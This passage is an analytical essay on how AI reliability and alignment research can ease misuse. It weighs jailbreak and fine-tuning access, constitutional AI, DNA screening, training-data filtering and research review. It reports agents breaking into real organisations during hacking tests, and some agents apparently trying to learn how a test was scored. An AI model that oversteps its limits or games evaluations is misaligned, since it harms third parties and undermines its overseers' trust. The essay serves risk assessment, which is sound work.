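OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT supports the first premise, since the model that followed instructions better also followed malicious ones better. How far the second premise holds depends on what access people have to the model. Anyone who can send it messages can try to talk it out of a refusal. Retraining it requires a fine-tuning service or a copy of the weights. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its internal activity, requires full access to its workings. An open-weight release gives everyone all three kinds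 of access, so harmlessness training does least to offset the lost protection there.

Researchers at Anthropic had already conceded something close to the third premise. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced constitutional AI in 2022, a method in which a model, rather than people, rates answers against written principles. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the paper's warning that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Someone who wanted a cruel model would no longer have to find people willing to reward cruelty, so the method may have removed a small accidental barrier.

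Some safety research need not raise the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's main example is robustness, which means keeping an AI's behaviour stable when its inputs are unfamiliar or hostile. A more robust model is harder to talk out of a refusal. Robustness research also doesn't try to change the model's aims, so they don't see as direct a path from it to a catastrophe as from research that does.

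That exemption looks too generous if accidental barriers count as protection. Rabanser and colleagues tested robustness partly by making an agent's tools fail. An agent that copes with a broken tool is more useful to an airline, but also to an intruder who has a version that doesn't refuse. Robustness strengthens a model's refusals, but if someone has removed them, it makes misuse more effective.

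### Would the improvement happen anyway?

Customers pay for reliable AI, so companies would improve reliability even without any particular research project. A project may only bring an improvement forward by a few months, in which case it adds little to misuse.

This is true of many projects, but it shrinks the benefits by the same proportion as the costs. A team that claims credit for three months of safer bookkeeping should also accept responsibility for three months of easier fraud. The objection is a reason to give both less weight, but it doesn't justify leaving out the costs.

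The benefit and the harm of reliability research can shrink by different amounts in two situations. The first is when a new defence will start on a fixed date. An improvement that arrives three months before the defence creates three months of danger that it would not have created afterwards. The second is when the method is published. A company can improve a model and keep the method to itself, but an academic team usually publishes its software. Anthropic reports that publicly available frameworks for offensive AI agents now reproduce much of the software behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Customers may benefit equally from a private improvement and a published one, but attackers benefit sooner from the published one.

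### A safeguard that burdens everyone

Errors are also a poorly targeted safeguard. If one user in 100,000 wants to cause serious harm, a fault that wastes an hour of every user's time takes 99,999 hours from honest users for each hour it takes from an attacker. Each honest user may also suffer more than an attacker does, because a business often needs every attempt to succeed, while many attackers need only one success.

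All this shows that nobody should add or preserve errors to protect the public. But removing errors can still remove some protection, which other safeguards may then need to replace. A landlord is right to free the painted-shut windows in a block of flats, because the tenants need air and a way out in a fire, but should notice that the ground-floor windows now need locks.

### Accidents

Unreliable AI can cause harm even when no user is malicious. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In the same month, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the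 test was scored than to steal the answers.

If reliability research prevents such accidents, it may easily avoid more harm than it adds through misuse. But these agents did competent work on targets they should have left alone. Research that only helps agents finish what they start would not have prevented the break-ins and might have made them worse.

Research that keeps agents within the limits their users set would have been much more useful, and it helps attackers less. It still helps them somewhat, because an agent that stays within an intruder's limits is less likely to trigger an alarm. "Reliability" can mean either kind of improvement, so a team that claims to prevent accidents should specify which one it is working on.

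### When defenders gain more

Defenders use reliable AI too. How the gains are split between attackers and defenders depends on how good the AI already is. For example, suppose an intruder has ten tries and needs one to succeed, while a defender has to make ten repairs and needs all of them to work.

| Success rate per try | Intruder succeeds at least once | Defender succeeds every time |
|---|---|---|
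| 10% | 65% | Practically never |
| 30% | 97% | Practically never |
| 90% | Practically always | 35% |
| 99% | Practically always | 90% |

The improvement from 10% to 30% helps only the intruder, while the improvement from 90% to 99% helps only the defender. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that failures don't expose the intruder, but the pattern suggests that the last stages of reliability research could make computer networks safer if defenders adopt the improvement. Anthropic says the Russian group whose agents rebuilt detected tools had shifted the burden back onto defenders, who used to slow attackers by publishing new ways to detect them.

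In biology, the attacker needs a long, unbroken run of successful steps, so improving reliability from 90% to 99% helps the attacker greatly. Hospitals and vaccine makers also can't respond nearly as fast as a software company can release a patch. The same gain in reliability could therefore reduce the danger from hacking while increasing the danger from biological weapons.

### A worked comparison

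An imaginary project shows how these considerations fit together. It brings forward by three months an improvement that makes a general-purpose agent, which millions of people use, much less prone to error. Its net value is

$$V = B + A - F - qH$$

where $B$ is the benefit to honest users, $A$ the value of the accidents it avoids, $F$ the fraud it adds, $q$ the added chance of a catastrophic outbreak and $H$ the cost of one.

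Suppose 30 million honest users each save $20, so $B$ is $600 million. Let $A$ be $100 million. Losses reported to the FBI are about $21 billion a year, or $5.25 billion in three months. If the better agent adds 2% to these losses, $F$ is $105 million. Let $H$ be $1 trillion, equivalent to 100,000 lives valued at $10 million each.

The chance of an outbreak is much harder to estimate. In the forecast for biological weapons, yearly risk eventually rises by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. For each rise, the table attributes a quarter of a year of the added risk to the project.

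| Rise in yearly risk of an outbreak | Expected loss over three months | Net value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | +$595 million |
| 0.1 points | $250 million | +$345 million |
| 0.24 points | $600 million | About zero |
| 1.1 points | $2,750 million | −$2,155 million |

Changing the assumption about outbreaks reverses the answer, and the other assumptions matter far less. With a rise of 0.1 points, the project remains worthwhile if honest users save half as much, if it adds twice as much fraud, or if it prevents no accidents. Bringing the improvement forward by one month instead of three would divide every figure by three without changing whether it is positive or negative.

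The last row overstates the harm from a single project, because the forecast rise comes from all the improvements in AI's advice together. A project responsible for a fifth of the rise would do about as much good as harm. The calculation also leaves out the benefit that many alignment researchers care about most, a lower chance that a powerful AI acts disastrously against people's wishes. If the project reduced the risk of an equally harmful disaster of that kind by 0.1 points a year, it would cancel the added risk in the second row. A fair account needs to include both this reduction and the rise in misuse, though nobody can estimate the reduction any better than the rise.

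A team can often use the comparison without a precise estimate. The outbreak term is close to zero for an agent that only reads invoices, but it may outweigh all the other terms for an agent that diagnoses failed virology experiments.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say alignment techniques may be worth using even if they inevitably make misuse more likely, depending on how large the benefit and the added risk are. Counting lost protection against a project therefore doesn't have to mean stopping it, though some researchers may fear that a funder or critic will use it for that. A loss too small to justify stopping a project can still change how a team carries it out. For example, researchers who want to know whether an agent can recover from mistakes in a long laboratory task could test it on making a food enzyme rather than on growing a virus.

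### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Errors protect the public by hindering misuse, but they also hinder harmless work such as bookkeeping. The best replacements would block only dangerous uses. Developers can try to achieve this by removing hazardous material from a model's training data. The model could then become more reliable at most work while still knowing little about pathogens.

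O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the method in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, and their unrelated abilities didn't noticeably suffer. This resistance could protect a model even after an open-weight release, which is an important advantage over refusal training, since a little fine-tuning can undo that.

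However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the conversation. An agent with a search tool might find information that its developers left out of its training data. The test models were also small, and a more capable model may work out some of what it never read. Anthropic found that distilled models can pick up dangerous abilities from conversations on other subjects, which also suggests that filtering may not be enough to keep those abilities out.

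Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because few accountants or programmers need to know much virology. But repairing software requires knowing how it fails, which is much of what an intruder needs to know.

### Trusted access

A developer can keep its most capable model, or a version that refuses less, for people whose identity and work it has checked. This is useful because the people AI's errors have hindered most are probably unskilled people acting alone, who would also find it hardest to pass such checks by, for example, posing as university virologists.

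The evidence is encouraging but indirect. Apart from one case of distillation, the misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Restricted access may explain part of this, but those models also had stricter filters and were available for only part of the period. Attackers who used them undetected would not appear in the report.

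Identity checks reveal little about intentions. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters, would presumably have passed one. Scientists at state-linked laboratories also have real credentials. Some criminals already steal ordinary access keys, and they can steal a verified customer's key too. The scheme also offers no protection once an open-weight model has the same abilities.

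### Screening orders for DNA

Synthetic DNA screening happens later, so it can stop an attacker whose AI has made no mistakes. A supplier compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Until recently, American suppliers did this voluntarily. Gammack, an executive at one of them, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip the checks may win the order. His reasoning is sound, even though his company would benefit if its rivals had to bear the same costs.

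The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the screening rules that the White House issued on 5 November 2026, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more units of genetic code, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must block any job that approved screening software hasn't cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST, a government standards agency, will test the software and the suppliers. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

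The rules don't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, which together include most of the people one might worry about. NTI says a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and wants Congress to extend the requirement to every supplier. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Science*, quotes specialists with further reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT finds some of the key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules apply only to new machines, only within the United States and only to synthesis, although scientists can alter DNA in other ways. Drew Endy of Stanford calls compulsory screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money for it.

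Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, even without a treaty, to keep their access to American customers.

Better AI can also make the screening itself less effective. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences evaded suppliers' screening software in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, and software companies sent out fixes before the study appeared, but someone has to keep paying for such fixes as AI improves.

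Screening might replace some of the lost protection. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% of suppliers screen, and each of those catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would then get the order filled 28% of the time. In the MIT study that Amodei cites, 36 of 38 companies filled a dangerous order.

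In the earlier example of a 20-step project, better advice raised a novice's chance of success from 1.5% to 10%. If the project depended on such an order, screening at this level would lower the chance to 2.8%. Screening would have to stop about 85% of orders to restore the original 1.5%.

The calculation fails if the buyer knows which suppliers don't screen, because those suppliers will fill the order every time. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies to keep attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through. They also want genetic material to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers, so that screening doesn't hinder them as much as AI's errors do. Screening doesn't help against fraud or hacking, where there is no comparable supplier to check orders.

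Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a more general reason to prefer safeguards of this kind. Measures such as independent risk assessments, clear liability for harm and checks on customers can reduce misuse without making AI less obedient to its legitimate users. They rarely force a choice between preventing misuse and preventing misalignment, as some alignment techniques may.

### How biology reviews risky research

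Biologists have argued for decades about dual-use research. The current American policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. Work that might have such a result needs a review.

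Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new rules are based on what the research could lead to. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the flexible review of borderline work because no lists can cover everything that biology will produce. That reasoning applies at least as well to AI, where a list of risky methods would soon be out of date.

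The review starts with the researchers, who state in writing whether their proposal could fall under the policy. If it might, they and a committee of at least five experts at their institution weigh its risks against its benefits and plan safeguards. A single independent board then advises the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable. The committee reviews the safeguards at least once a year. If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researchers must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work raised no concern.

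Broad rules can block useful work. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, says the categories in the federal policy on gain-of-function research are so broad that shutting down the work in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Reliability research is an even broader category. Almost any improvement in AI would help some attacker a little, so a ban on everything that might help attackers would cover most of the field.

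The biology policy also depends on federal grants, which many AI companies don't need. It doesn't cover purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a country or institution on a list of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will instead monitor AI's use in biology. The policy's review therefore begins when somebody plans to make or alter an agent in a laboratory. AI research has no such natural point to begin a review, because a finished model can go from the computer to millions of users in a day.

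### A proportionate practice for AI research

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose that technical papers on alignment routinely include a short assessment of whether the technique makes dangerous misuse easier. They also want safety tests to consider misuse by a model's own designers and by thieves who steal its weights. A reliability project could meet the first request by answering four questions:

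- Which kinds of misuse does the fault now hinder, and would one undetected mistake ruin them?
- How much sooner will attackers have the improvement because of this project?
- Will the team publish software or weights, or offer the improvement only through a service that it can monitor?
- What could replace the lost protection, and when will it be ready?

Most projects could answer these questions in a paragraph. A fuller review makes sense only where the answers point to serious harm, for instance when the work would let agents complete long biological projects without supervision. Suppose a research community produces 10,000 reliability projects a year, the short assessment takes half an hour and a full review takes 40 hours. If 2% need the full review, the total is 13,000 hours, compared with 400,000 hours if every project were reviewed in full.

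Teams benefit from finding their own work harmless, and many would soon paste in the same reassuring paragraph each time. Random audits like those in biology would address this with little effort. An independent reviewer could check a sample of the projects that reported no concern, and a journal, funder or company could require a second review of work whose results were much stronger than expected. Companies would most need such outside checks, since they do much of the work and can keep it secret.

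A review also has to be able to change a team's plans. It might lead the team to choose safer test tasks, give an improved hacking agent to defenders first, or offer a model as a service instead of releasing its weights. In a few cases it might justify a delay. For example, a team could finish a method that would mainly improve long biological work in July 2027, three months before the American rules on synthetic DNA take full effect. Waiting until October would delay the benefit to honest users by three months. The wait would be easier to justify if Congress had by then extended the rules to private buyers, because otherwise many of the people the team was worried about could still order from a supplier that doesn't check.
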